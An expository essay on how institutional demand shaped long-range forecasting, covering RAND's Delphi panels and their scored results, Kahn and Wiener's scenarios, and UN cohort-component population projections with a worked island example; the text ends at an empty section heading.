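# How institutional demand created long-range forecasting, and what it implies for AI

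## What long-range forecasting is and who first paid for it

Long-range forecasting means saying what will or may happen ten or more years ahead. Writers and scholars have tried it for centuries, but after 1945 it became paid work. Armed forces wanted to know which weapons to develop, governments wanted to know what their pension schemes would cost, and oil and electricity companies wanted to know how much their customers would buy decades later. Institutional demand is an organization's need for a statement about the future, backed by money or authority. This demand created a profession, but it is harder to establish whether it also shaped the profession's methods and the direction of its mistakes. This question has come up again now that companies, funders and governments make decisions based on forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI).

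### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and plans

A town council has to decide how big a new primary school should be. The building will stand for fifty years, so most of its pupils are not yet born. A clerk assumes that today's birth rates and house moves will continue, and calculates that the school would have 600 pupils in twenty years. This is a projection, a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, without a claim that they will. The council's planner expects families to keep getting smaller and thinks the most likely number is 520. This is a forecast, which the OTexts textbook *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines as a prediction made "as accurately as possible, given all of the information available". The twenty years it covers are called the forecast horizon.

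A councillor then writes two pages about a town whose one big factory has closed, and two more about a town with a new railway line. These are scenarios, which describe possible futures and are usually presented side by side without probabilities. The UN's climate panel says in a glossary entry, reproduced by openmod, that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Finally the council makes a plan, which is a decision about what to do. It votes to build for 580 pupils and to keep the field next door in case it needs more room.

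The contested distinction is the one between projection and forecast. The demographer Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traces it to the mid-1940s, when the American birth rate rose, contrary to official figures. The agencies were embarrassed and had reason to fear that the public would start to distrust the census too. They could not stop producing the figures, because demand stayed strong despite the errors. So they began to call the figures projections, which shielded the agencies from blame, and users went on reading them as forecasts. Keyfitz calls this a useful fiction.

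Britain's statistics office, the ONS, still separates projections from forecasts, stating that its national population projections "are not forecasts". The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, calls this a distinction without a difference, and *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* (1999) recommends the word "forecast" wherever there is any predictive intent, even an implicit one. Climate science has a better case for the distinction. CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* defines a climate projection as a simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, and since governments can change emissions, it makes sense to state the result conditionally. Population offices have a weaker case. The British government's actuaries, in GAD's *2022-based population projections*, ask readers not to treat the main projection as a forecast, yet they describe its assumptions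 as the ones considered "to best reflect patterns of future fertility, mortality, and net migration", which on any ordinary reading shows predictive intent.

### Promises that outlast careers

Pensions clearly show why institutions need long-range forecasts. Somebody who starts work at twenty may still be drawing a pension at ninety, so the trustees of the American state pension system test every year whether its money will last for 75 years. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) covers the years to 2100. Under the report's assumptions, reserves worth 151 percent of a year's costs at the start of 2026 will run out in 2034. The Social Security Administration also totals income and cost over an infinite horizon. Power stations, oil fields and bombers require forecasts over a shorter span, because the owner spends the money years before the first kilowatt-hour,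 barrel or flight and cannot get it back if the need never arises.

A forecast can be useful to such an organization even when it is wrong. Keyfitz gives the example of a telephone company that plans its telephones, exchanges and lines from one population figure for the year 2000. Whatever the population turns out to be, the parts will fit each other. The demographer Hoem, in *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts*, argues that the chief purpose of a population forecast is to improve planning and decisions, and that accuracy cannot be the only aim or even the main one. This is sensible, but it also means that a buyer can be content with a forecast for a long time without knowing whether it is accurate.

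The buyer of a population forecast typically has to wait 20 or 30 years to see its errors. That is about the length of a working life, so Keyfitz notes that we would learn how good a demographer's early forecasts were only once the demographer was old. Forecasters of unemployment or interest rates see their errors within months and can correct their methods. Keyfitz thought this explained why most of America's experienced demographers had given up forecasting while many leading economists had not. Publishing a forecast makes even a late check harder to interpret, because people react to what they read. Hoem calls the resulting changes in accuracy "publication effects". Keyfitz doubted that these matter for population, since nobody understands well enough what drives births. That may be true of a national birth rate, but it is less convincing for the town, where young families might move in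 because they have heard that a large new school is coming.

It therefore helps to know five things about any long-range forecast: who paid for it and for what decision, how far ahead it looks, what form it takes, who checks the result, and which error would hurt the buyer more. For American pensions, the decision is about taxes and benefits, the horizon is 75 years, and the form is a projection with pass-or-fail tests. The trustees redo the projection each year and explain what changed. This checks its consistency long before it can be checked against events. An overly optimistic projection leaves retirees short of money, while an overly pessimistic one leads to unnecessary tax increases or pension cuts.

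A shortfall and a surplus seldom cost the same. Suppose a missing school place costs the town three times as much as an empty one, because the council must rent huts and hire buses. Another place is worth building as long as three times the chance that a child will need it exceeds the chance that it will stay empty. The council should therefore add places until the chance that the next one will be needed falls to one in four, which gives the school a 75 percent chance of being big enough. In general, if a shortfall costs *a* per unit and a surplus costs *b*, the best size is the one that will suffice with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

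This is why a council with a forecast of 520 pupils can reasonably build for 580. Three times out of four it will have spare places, even though nobody has made a mistake. But if a report gives 580 as the expected number of pupils, that forecast is too high, and a reader who sees only the published figure can't tell whether the council added a safety margin or the forecaster was biased.

### Before 1945

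Long-range forecasting existed before 1945. Since the eighteenth century, life insurers had used tables of death rates to price policies lasting decades. The Social Security trustees' 2026 report was their 86th, according to NCPSSM's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026), which puts the first in about 1941. In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2012) traces what the 1960s called forecasting to interwar state planning and to the much older practice of national accounting, which measures a whole country's income and output. Soviet planners had a "plan prognosis" to go with their five-year plans. On Wall Street, after the crash of 1929, statistical forecasters took over an investment advice business that had once belonged to fortune-tellers, according to Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018).

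Many histories of long-range forecasting begin in 1945. Hines's *When Did It Start?* chooses December of that year, when the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND, the research group that later became the RAND Corporation. It also considers two earlier candidates, the novelist H. G. Wells's 1902 call for a science of the future and an American presidential committee's 1933 report on social trends. Its test is whether formal methods were used on a continuing basis, and it rules out the 1933 committee because no lasting institution came of it. The test is reasonable, but continuing work needs a customer who keeps paying for it. A history that uses this test will therefore find institutional demand at the origin of the field more or less by definition, so the date is not evidence that demand shaped the methods.

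### A struggle over what the future was

Andersson's own explanation is political. She argues that people fought over the future during the Cold War, some believing that experts could study it scientifically through traces it was already leaving, and others that human beings make it through imagination and will. Olaf Helmer of RAND took the scientific view. His group is best known for the Delphi method, which questions experts in several rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Helmer promised a theory of prediction that would let governments handle social problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

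The wish to know Soviet nuclear strategy drove the military part of this work. Andersson traces the civilian funding to the Ford Foundation and to the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals whose links with the CIA became public in 1967. Marxism was a theory of where history was going, and its opponents wanted one of their own. The Soviet Union had its own forecasting, *prognostik*, which served the plan and the party. Critics such as the journalist Robert Jungk and the peace researcher Johan Galtung opposed both the Western and the Soviet work. A book they edited in 1969 warned that governments, armed forces and large companies had ordered and financed at least four fifths of all research on the future.

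That figure is weak evidence because it comes from campaigners and fits their case suspiciously well. Andersson's evidence on the funders is stronger because she read the Ford Foundation's grant files, though she warns that many other archives remain closed. Her history does not settle how the funding affected the forecasts themselves. She writes in *The Future of the World* that she was more interested in the contest between rival claims to influence the future than in whether the predictions came true. But she argues that forecasters rarely tried to describe the probable future objectively and were looking for ways to influence what people did. If she is right, the buyers were not paying mainly for accuracy.

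The French made this a doctrine, which they called *prospective*. Durance (2012), in *De Gaston Berger à la Datar*, divides its early history among three men: Gaston Berger conceived it, Pierre Massé brought it into the national planning office, and Jérôme Monod developed it at the regional planning agency. Berger was a philosopher who had managed a fertilizer plant and then ran French higher education. In the 1950s he worked out his ideas for the employers' federation, as a way to train business leaders to make decisions, and in 1957 he founded a centre where managers, officials and scholars could think about the future together. He said in a 1960 broadcast that to look ahead "means seeing that there is a future to be made" (quoted in UP' Magazine's *Foresight*).

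Massé gave the idea a procedure. He had begun with running hydroelectric reservoirs, which he calls a simple case in *Le Plan ou l'Anti-hasard* because there is a single decision-maker and the uncertainty reduces to probabilities. A nation has millions of decision-makers, so Massé wanted the planning office to hold a strategy in the game-theory sense, which Andersson and Prat (2015) describe in *Gouverner le « long terme »* as a set of conditional decisions (if this happens, we do that) for every circumstance that might arise. The office would sort the possible lines of development into favourable and unfavourable ones and use its influence to encourage the first and close off the second. Such work is very hard to judge as right or wrong, because if the favourable future fails to arrive, the fault may lie with the forecast, the policy, or people who did not cooperate.

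### Other explanations

Buyers may have paid for this work without much influence on how it was done. The methods may instead follow from the subject. Population trends change slowly. Keyfitz shows that if every couple in a fast-growing poor country suddenly had just enough children to replace themselves, about 2.2, the population could still rise by 70 percent over the next half-century, because so many future parents are already alive. Oil prices have no such momentum. On this view, forecasters would project populations and write scenarios about oil no matter who was paying. Finding two buyers with opposed interests who use the same method on the same subject and miss in the same direction would support this explanation. If their methods differ, the subject cannot fully explain the choice of method.

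Methods may also follow from the tools. Forecasters in the 1960s credited their methods to the computer, which could handle more data than any earlier planner could. If they were right, methods should change for many buyers at about the same time when a new tool arrives, and stay the same when only a buyer's worries change. The French planning office provides a small test of the second prediction. After the student revolt and general strike of May 1968, its interest in the long term shifted from improving decisions in general to fear of social upheaval, and it began to commission research on French society. By 1974 a research institute working for it had compiled a file of more than a thousand social indicators. Yet Andersson and Prat observe that this social forecasting repeated the logic of the state's existing economic models, so the office's new fear changed the topic but not the method.

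Or the forecasters' own ideas may have driven the field. In that case a method should exist before it has a buyer, move with its inventors from job to job and survive the loss of a sponsor. The best early example is the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel, whom the Ford Foundation paid from the early 1960s to produce essays on the future of democratic institutions. He became more interested in how anyone can reason about the future at all, and argued in *The Art of Conjecture* that the purpose was to choose between desirable and undesirable futures rather than to attach probabilities to them. The foundation's officers complained that he had strayed, and in 1967 they let the grant lapse. He took his ideas to the French planning office, which was already interested in *prospective*. The foundation had not dictated his ideas, but he still needed someone to pay for his work. This suggests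 a weaker claim about demand: buyers may choose among methods that others have invented, and the methods without a buyer fall out of use.

The pattern of errors is a sharper test of whether demand biases forecasts than the history of methods. If demand does bias them, forecasters should tend to make the kind of error that harms the buyer less, and that tendency should shift when the relative harms change. If the errors come from the subject, the tools or the ideas of the time, forecasters with nothing at stake should have missed in the same direction and by about as much.

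## RAND and the US Air Force

The US Army Air Forces came out of the Second World War with new jets, guided rockets and atomic bombs. Its commanders had to choose which to develop further, and a bomber ordered in 1946 would not reach the squadrons until well into the 1950s. They also wanted to keep the scientists who had advised them during the war. Early in 1946 they gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a contract, called Project RAND, for a continuing study of air warfare that would lead to recommendations on methods and equipment. The project's first report, that May, was a design for a satellite, eleven years before anyone launched one. In 1948 the project left Douglas and became the RAND Corporation, an independent non-profit whose main customer was the newly separate Air Force. In its fiftieth-anniversary volume on this work, RAND counts the foundations of the American space programme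 and of email among the results.

The Air Force had no past record to consult for a missile that nobody had built or a nuclear war that nobody had fought. RAND's main tool was systems analysis, which compares whole systems (bombers together with their bases, tankers and crews) by what they cost and how well they would perform against a future enemy. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) explained the method for the Air Force. The results were only as good as the inputs, many of which were guesses, such as how accurate a missile would be in ten years or how many aircraft Soviet defences would shoot down.

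In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer later gave the reasoning for organizing such guesses. They argued that governments plan ten to fifty years ahead whether or not anybody can predict that far, so "the use of intuitive forecasting as a basis for long-range planning is unavoidable". Planners can only choose between casual guesses and guesses collected with some care from people who know the subject. Questionnaires keep the experts apart, so that nobody goes along with the most eminent person in the room or clings to a position taken in public. This is a good argument for trying the method, but only tests can show whether it makes the guesses more accurate.

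### Bombs on American factories

RAND researchers had earlier tried to combine the published tips of horse-racing experts, which could be checked against the results within a day. In the early 1950s Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey turned to a question whose answer only a nuclear war could test. They asked seven people how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three-quarters. They specified bombs of 20 kilotons, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and supplied figures on production and the location of targets. Four of the seven were economists, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability.

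The seven answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* gives the results. First-round answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100. By the fifth round they ranged from 167 to 360, a ratio of about two, and the median had risen from 200 to 276.

The work stayed secret for ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experts' range narrowed from 50 to 5,000 in the first round to 167 to 360 in the last. The first range was too wide to plan with, so it is easy to see why the Air Force would like the method. But if the true number was 1,000, the narrowing excluded it.

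### Six panels

In 1963 Helmer applied the method to the future in general. He and T. J. Gordon, a consultant to RAND, set up panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 responded. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and 7 were RAND consultants, so slightly over half had ties to the organization. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, and Bertrand de Jouvenel, whose own project on the future had a Ford Foundation grant at the time. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

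In the first round, the science panel suggested possible breakthroughs, which Gordon and Helmer condensed into a list of 49. In the second, the members estimated how likely each breakthrough was in each of several periods. Their answers on ten items agreed well enough for Gordon and Helmer to announce a consensus and invite objections. From the other 39, Gordon and Helmer picked 17 that they thought worth pursuing. In the last two rounds, the members saw the panel's current opinion on these items, gave new dates, and explained their reasons if they disagreed with the majority. The results are medians, each with a range covering the middle half of the answers.

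The panels agreed less about events further off, and the spread of their answers grew roughly in proportion to the distance. If the median date for an event was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For a median of 2000, that means roughly 1988 to 2024. The date by which respondents were 90 percent confident an event would happen was about 1.8 times as far ahead as the date by which they were 50 percent confident.

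The weapons panel's questions show the customer's needs most clearly. Its members gave one date for each weapon if spending went on as before and another for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. Someone who only wants to know the future has little use for a pair of dates like this, but it is just what someone who sets a research budget needs. Gordon and Helmer then went through the other panels' results looking for military uses. Cheap oral contraceptives suggested covertly dosing an enemy's water supply, and control of gravity suggested lifting enemy troops off the ground. They left readers to judge what these ideas were worth. The panel's own list of weapons ended with mind reading. ("Most minds aren't worth reading", one respondent commented.)

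The Air Force's influence on the answers is less clear. The panel on preventing war put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 percent, and thought it would most probably start from a political crisis or a small war. It considered 42 ways to reduce the danger. The three it found most desirable were stronger conventional forces for the West, better protection for the command system and the forces that would strike back, and weapons on both sides that could survive an attack but could not launch a surprise one. Unilateral American steps toward disarmament came last. These rankings seem closer to RAND's views than to the Air Force's. RAND's strategists had spent a decade arguing that American nuclear forces must be able to survive a first strike. A conventional build-up would have sent much of the money to the Army rather than the Air Force, and the panel's sixth choice was a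 United Nations police force that no country could veto.

### How a forecast moved by 67 years

One of the science panel's items began as the "popular use of personality control drugs". In the second round, Gordon and Helmer used each member's spread of probabilities to calculate the year by which that member gave it a 50 percent chance of happening. (Surveys of AI researchers still ask for such dates.) The median was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1984 to 2050.

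Gordon and Helmer suspected that panelists had understood the question in different ways, so in the third questionnaire they specified widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions. The median moved to 2000 and the range to 1980–2033. For the fourth round they reworded the question again, to exclude alcohol and to refer to changes in personality characteristics. They also told the panel that the majority expected this by 2000, while a minority thought it would take fifty years or more because research had barely begun and society would resist. The median moved to 1983 and the range shrank to 1980–2000.

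In about four months the forecast had moved 67 years earlier, and it is impossible to say why. The wording had changed twice, and from the third round on the members named the year themselves. The panel had also changed, from 11 respondents in the second round to 18 in the third and 23 in the fourth, so at least 12 of the people behind the final figure had not contributed to the first one. Figures in the study's appendix imply that 36 people served on the science panel in all, of whom 17 answered only one questionnaire and three answered all four. Gordon and Helmer guessed that sharper wording had narrowed the range, and were even less sure what had moved the median.

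There was some social pressure too. In the third round, members had to write down a reason if they dated the drugs before 1987 or after 2013, but could leave the next box blank if they chose a year within that range, which busy people may well prefer. This cannot be the whole explanation for the drugs, though, because the final median of 1983 lay outside the range. Another item, chemical control of hereditary defects, went through the same rounds with the same turnover, and its median hardly moved. It was 1993 at first and 2000 in the next two rounds, while the range shrank from 51 years to 20.

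One of the automation panel's questions shows how much wording could affect the answers. It originally asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a question about when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, then 1990 in the next round. Because the new question, though better, was a different one, the narrower spread of answers is little evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

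Across all the questions that the panels answered more than once, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. RAND then studied whether such agreement brings people closer to the truth, using questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that most of the convergence came between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy improved over the rounds where he could check it. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives evidence for Delphi over committee meetings. In the experiments it reports, which were done for the Air Force, anonymous feedback more often improved a group's answers, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse.

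A later experiment helps to explain where the improvement comes from. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, put 20 general-knowledge questions to two groups. Giving people one relevant fact made them more accurate than telling them the median and middle range of the group's answers, but telling them in more detail how their colleagues had answered did not. So a group can gain from exchanging facts, and somebody usually has a relevant one when the question is general knowledge. It is much less clear what facts a panel in 1963 could have exchanged about the date of fusion power.

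### What happened

Many of the forecasts in the 1964 study have now come due.

| Forecast | Median answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | between 1968 and 1970 | July 1969 |
| Automated language translators | about 1972 | rough translation by 1970, fluent translation in the 2010s |
| World population in 1984 | 4.3 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | no fusion power station yet |
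| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | no such machine until the 2020s |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | about 6.1 billion |

Later accounts give 1972 for translation. This fits the order of the science panel's medians, in which translators come after new synthetic materials (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (1975). The automation panel, whose version of the question required correct grammar, put translators later, between 1974 and 1979. By 1970 the Air Force was using a program called Systran to turn Russian technical papers into rough English, so a lenient judge could count the science panel's forecast as correct. The automation panel's forecast was wrong, because grammatical translation of ordinary text took another four decades. The forecast about personality drugs is just as hard to score. Tranquillizers such as Valium were among the most prescribed drugs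 in America in the 1970s, but it is debatable whether they change personality.

There is no such doubt about fusion and the IQ machine. Gordon and Helmer defined the IQ machine as one that could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. General-purpose models that could do this arrived in about 2023, more than thirty years after the median date and well after the middle range of 1984–2000. The automation panel had expected such a machine to come before newspapers delivered electronically and printed at home.

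The Moon landing was the panels' best success, and Gordon and Helmer explained it in advance. Their space specialists agreed closely about the next fifteen years because they knew the official timetable and expected to keep to it. In 1963 the government had already decided to pay for the landing, which had a deadline and a very large budget. The same specialists expected that by 1984 people would have flown past Mars and Venus and set up a permanent base on the Moon, and that they would have landed on Mars by 2000. None of this happened, because the specialists had assumed that the government would keep paying, and NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s.

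Simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the population panel. At 2 percent a year, roughly the growth rate of the early 1960s, the 3.1 billion people that the study assumed for 1963 would have become about 6.5 billion in 2000. That is too high, but the error is only about a third the size of the panel's, whose figure was too low. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the experts' forecasts were well below any simple extrapolation, and wondered whether the experts would have remained so optimistic after another round or two. The panel had counted on people to accept birth control. It expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but the world reached that number in 2022.

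The errors seem to reflect a shared faith in technology more than a safety margin for the Air Force. An air force has good reason to prefer early dates for enemy weapons, because expecting a weapon too early means spending money too soon, while expecting it too late may mean losing a war. If that preference had driven the forecasts, the weapons panel should have erred on the early side and the other panels much less. But the forecasts for fusion and the IQ machine were also decades too early, and the Air Force stood to lose little from a late date for either. The population forecast was too low, which fits a faith in contraceptives but has no obvious military motive. The Air Force may still have had some influence, because half the respondents had ties to RAND and the study did not report their answers separately from the outsiders'.

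### Objections from inside and outside

Gordon and Helmer published a long list of faults in their own study. The panels had changed too much from round to round, and they thought that contracts might have kept members from dropping out. Two months between questionnaires was too long. Perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and some asked for the exact date of something that happens gradually. Experts had answered questions outside their expertise, and volunteers from other panels had joined in, so Gordon and Helmer proposed that future respondents rate their own competence on each question. They had no panel on international relations. They also accepted that a median can hide the view of a lone dissenter who turns out to be right. Circulating dissenters' reasons was meant to counter this, but they admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons. The method also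 could not predict breakthroughs that nobody expected.

One panellist objected that if publishing a forecast changes what people do, it may be logically impossible to publish a correct one. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after a forecaster announces its probability as *x*. The announcement is correct if *f*(*x*) = *x*. If *f* has no sudden jumps, some *x* must satisfy this, because *f*(*x*) cannot be below *x* when *x* is 0 or above it when *x* is 1. For example, if warnings of war make governments more careful, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.3 − 0.2*x*, then announcing a 25 percent chance of war produces a 25 percent chance.

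The proof is sound, but it leaves a problem unresolved because a self-fulfilling forecast, unlike a self-defeating one, can have more than one correct value. When it does, the forecaster is in effect choosing which future to bring about. Gordon and Helmer emphatically rejected the idea that publishing their results might affect history. This is hard to reconcile with the weapons panel's pairs of dates, since an air force that learns it can have a weapon in half the time may well decide to get it sooner.

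RAND produced a much harsher assessment ten years later, also with Air Force funding. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, held the method to the professional standards for psychological tests and social experiments, and called it "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". He found that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of lay people, and that organizers had no consistent way of deciding who counted as an expert. He also found that the feedback nudged the group toward agreement, and that organizers presented the resulting opinions as if they were systematic predictions. Sackman wanted to keep Delphi only as an informal aid to thinking and replace it everywhere else with properly designed questionnaires.

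Two replies to Sackman appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but objected that Sackman had blamed the method for the way people used it. Joseph Coates replied that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a means of reaching considered judgments, not of collecting scientific data. The standard handbook, Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), similarly defined the technique as a way of structuring communication in a group that faces a complex problem. Two years later, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* acknowledged some disenchantment with the field and proposed a new standard, judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

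Goldschmidt's point is fair, since nothing in the method requires a panel to lose most of its members between rounds. The other replies defend Delphi with a weaker claim, that structured discussion is useful to the people who take part. That may well be true, but it makes a median date of 1986 for fusion a record of a conversation, which the format invites readers to mistake for a forecast. Population offices had protected themselves in much the same way when they began to call their forecasts projections.

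The Delphi method spread despite the dispute. The aerospace company TRW ran its own long-range studies in the mid-1960s. Helmer left RAND and in 1968 co-founded the Institute for the Future, a research group whose *Our Future History* traces its approach back to his Delphi work. Intelligence officers used the method for the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971). Helmer's continued work on Delphi after leaving RAND, and its use elsewhere despite its first sponsor's doubts, are evidence that forecasters' own ideas matter. But TRW and the CIA, like the Air Force, had to make decisions about things that did not exist yet or that an adversary was hiding, and they had experts but no data.

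### Herman Kahn and the year 2000

The Air Force's needs did not dictate the method, since its forecasters used different ones. Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked at RAND in the same years as Helmer, became famous for scenarios, which he wrote to make officers think through how a nuclear war might start, continue and end. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* presents Kahn's scenarios and Delphi as alternative forecasting tools. A Delphi panel gives a planner a number to put into a calculation, while a scenario gives a chain of events, which is more useful to somebody who does not yet know what to calculate. The Air Force wanted both, and the choice between them depended a good deal on the forecaster's temperament.

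Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold studies of the future to governments and companies. One client was the oil company Shell, whose planners later wrote their own scenarios. One surviving government study, written for NASA, is *Domestic and World Trends (1980-2000) Affecting the Future of Aviation* (Friedman, Overholt and colleagues, 1975). It examines how the world might change over the period when NASA's research would be turning into aircraft. Anthony Wiener, who co-wrote the institute's best-known book with Kahn, led the project.

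That book, *The Year 2000* (1967), grew out of papers for a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Kahn and Wiener described a "surprise-free" world, in which existing trends carry on, and then variations on it. These scenarios are hard to score for accuracy because Kahn and Wiener did not say that any one of them would come about. But they also listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century, with separate lists for less likely and more radical ones. The hundred included home computers and two-way pocket phones, as well as programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

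For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of judges score Kahn and Wiener's list, and they rated about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener seem to have meant a confidence of about 90 to 95 percent by "very likely", so they should have had five to ten failures, but they had about 55. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed this partly to steady trends, since computing power kept getting cheaper for the whole period and nothing comparable happened to flying platforms.

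Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this and similar exercises for Open Philanthropy in 2019, in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, and was wary of drawing much from them. Many of the forecasts are too ambiguous for a judge to mark with confidence. For example, a forecast of improved fabrics is true on almost any reading, and whether a forecast of some control of the weather came true depends on what counts as control. This ambiguity affects the exact score more than it affects the assessment of Kahn and Wiener's confidence. Even if half of the forecasts judged to be failures were actually correct, and all of those judged to be successes were too, only about 73 percent of the list would be correct.

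Muehlhauser also cautions that the exercise has no baseline. A score of 45 percent would be poor if the predictions were safe bets but impressive if they were long shots, and there is no other list from 1967, by engineers or newspaper readers, to compare it with. The score can therefore show that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but not whether they knew more about the future than other people did. It also doesn't link their overconfidence to a particular customer. Hudson's clients had a reason to want a long list, since a company loses only a few minutes by reading about artificial moons but might lose a market by not reading about pocket phones. That was no reason to call everything on the list very likely. Helmer's panels had made the same kind of error three years earlier, for a different buyer and with a different method.

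## The United Nations and world population

The United Nations wanted population forecasts for every country. Governments can count people, whereas RAND's experts were guessing about weapons that nobody had built. The demand for population forecasts slightly predates the UN. In September 1944, at a Chicago conference on food in international relations, Frank Notestein, who ran the Office of Population Research at Princeton, gave a paper on how the world's population would grow. He said that sensible planning should assume that the world "will have at least 3 billion people by the year 2000". *World Population Prospects* (Buettner, 2020), a history by a former assistant director of the UN's Population Division, begins with this paper.

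Notestein also had a theory, now called the demographic transition, that death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later, so a population grows quickly in between and then stops growing. He sorted the world's populations by how far along they were in this transition. In October 1946 the UN set up a Population Commission, with a Population Division as its secretariat and Notestein as the Division's first director.

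In 1947 the Commission noted that the need for estimates and forecasts was "extremely large", and it ranked what UN bodies needed. They most needed a current population total for every country, all for the same recent date. Breakdowns by age and sex came next, along with forecasts for 1948 to 1950, and longer-range forecasts came last. In 1949 the Division published its first study, which covered 1920 to 1947, and in 1951 it published its first projections for the world.

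The UN serves every member state, so it needs population tables that are comparable across countries. An agency dividing food aid or vaccines between two countries cannot use one total from 1938 and another from 1946. The tables also need regular revision, because each new census makes some of the old figures wrong. The Division moved from a five-year to a two-year cycle in the 1980s. It states its assumptions, so a government that dislikes its country's figure can dispute a specific assumption. It also publishes high, medium and low variants, so its reputation doesn't rest on a single number. Demand has kept growing. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, the 2024 revision covers 237 countries and areas and uses 1,910 censuses, and about a quarter of the indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals rely on it.

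These needs explain the form of the UN's projections better than they explain the method. The economist Edwin Cannan used much the same method to project the population of England and Wales in 1895, half a century before the UN existed.

### Carrying each age group forward

Every projection starts from the demographic balancing equation, in which population change equals births minus deaths plus net migration (Goodkind 2023, *Population Estimates and Projections*). The cohort-component method applies this equation to each age group separately, because rates of birth, death and migration vary with age.

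Imagine an island with 1,200 people under 20, 860 aged 20 to 39, and 600 aged 40 to 59. To keep the sums short, suppose that nobody lives past 60, that only women aged 20 to 39 have children, and that half of each group are women. The calculation moves forward 20 years at a time, so everyone who survives moves up exactly one group. Call the three groups *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃. The first step is to age the survivors and add net migrants:

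*N*₂(*t* + 1) = *s*₁*N*₁(*t*) + *M*₂

*N*₃(*t* + 1) = *s*₂*N*₂(*t*) + *M*₃

Here *s* is the share of a group that survives the period and *M* is the number of people who move in, minus those who leave. The second step is to calculate births from the average number of women of childbearing age during the period:

*B* = *F* × ½ × [*N*₂(*t*) + *N*₂(*t* + 1)] / 2

*F* is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The last step is to fill the youngest group with the newborns who survive to the end of the period:

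*N*₁(*t* + 1) = *s*₀*B* + *M*₁

Suppose that *s*₀ is 0.98, *s*₁ is 0.95, *s*₂ is 0.9, nobody migrates, and women have two children each. After 20 years the 1,200 young people have become 1,140 adults aged 20 to 39, and the 860 have become 774. The middle group has averaged 1,000 people, of whom 500 are women. These women have had 1,000 children, of whom 980 are alive. The second period repeats these steps from the new numbers. The table also shows what happens if women have three children each.

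| Age | Start | 2 children: after 20 years | 2 children: after 40 years | 3 children: after 20 years | 3 children: after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,200 | 980 | 1,015 | 1,470 | 1,864 |
| 20–39 | 860 | 1,140 | 931 | 1,140 | 1,397 |
| 40–59 | 600 | 774 | 1,026 | 774 | 1,026 |
| Total | 2,660 | 2,894 | 2,972 | 3,384 | 4,287 |

At the island's death rates, women need about 2.15 children each for a generation to replace itself. If they have two, the population should eventually shrink, but it grows by 12 percent in the first 40 years because the large group of young people has yet to become parents. If they have three instead of two, the number of adults after 20 years is the same, but the total population is 17 percent larger. After 40 years it is 44 percent larger. A demographer's forecast can therefore look accurate for a couple of decades even if its fertility assumption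 is badly wrong.

*How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman, 1998) describes the UN projections from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which the Division did this for each sex in five-year age groups, country by country, and added up the results. The arithmetic does not explain why people have children. *Too few people?*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, describes long-term demographic forecasting as "superb technique" with "an almost complete lack of predictive theory". That seems right, because forecasters have to supply *F* for every country and every future period, and the method gives them no way to choose it.

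### From variants to probabilities

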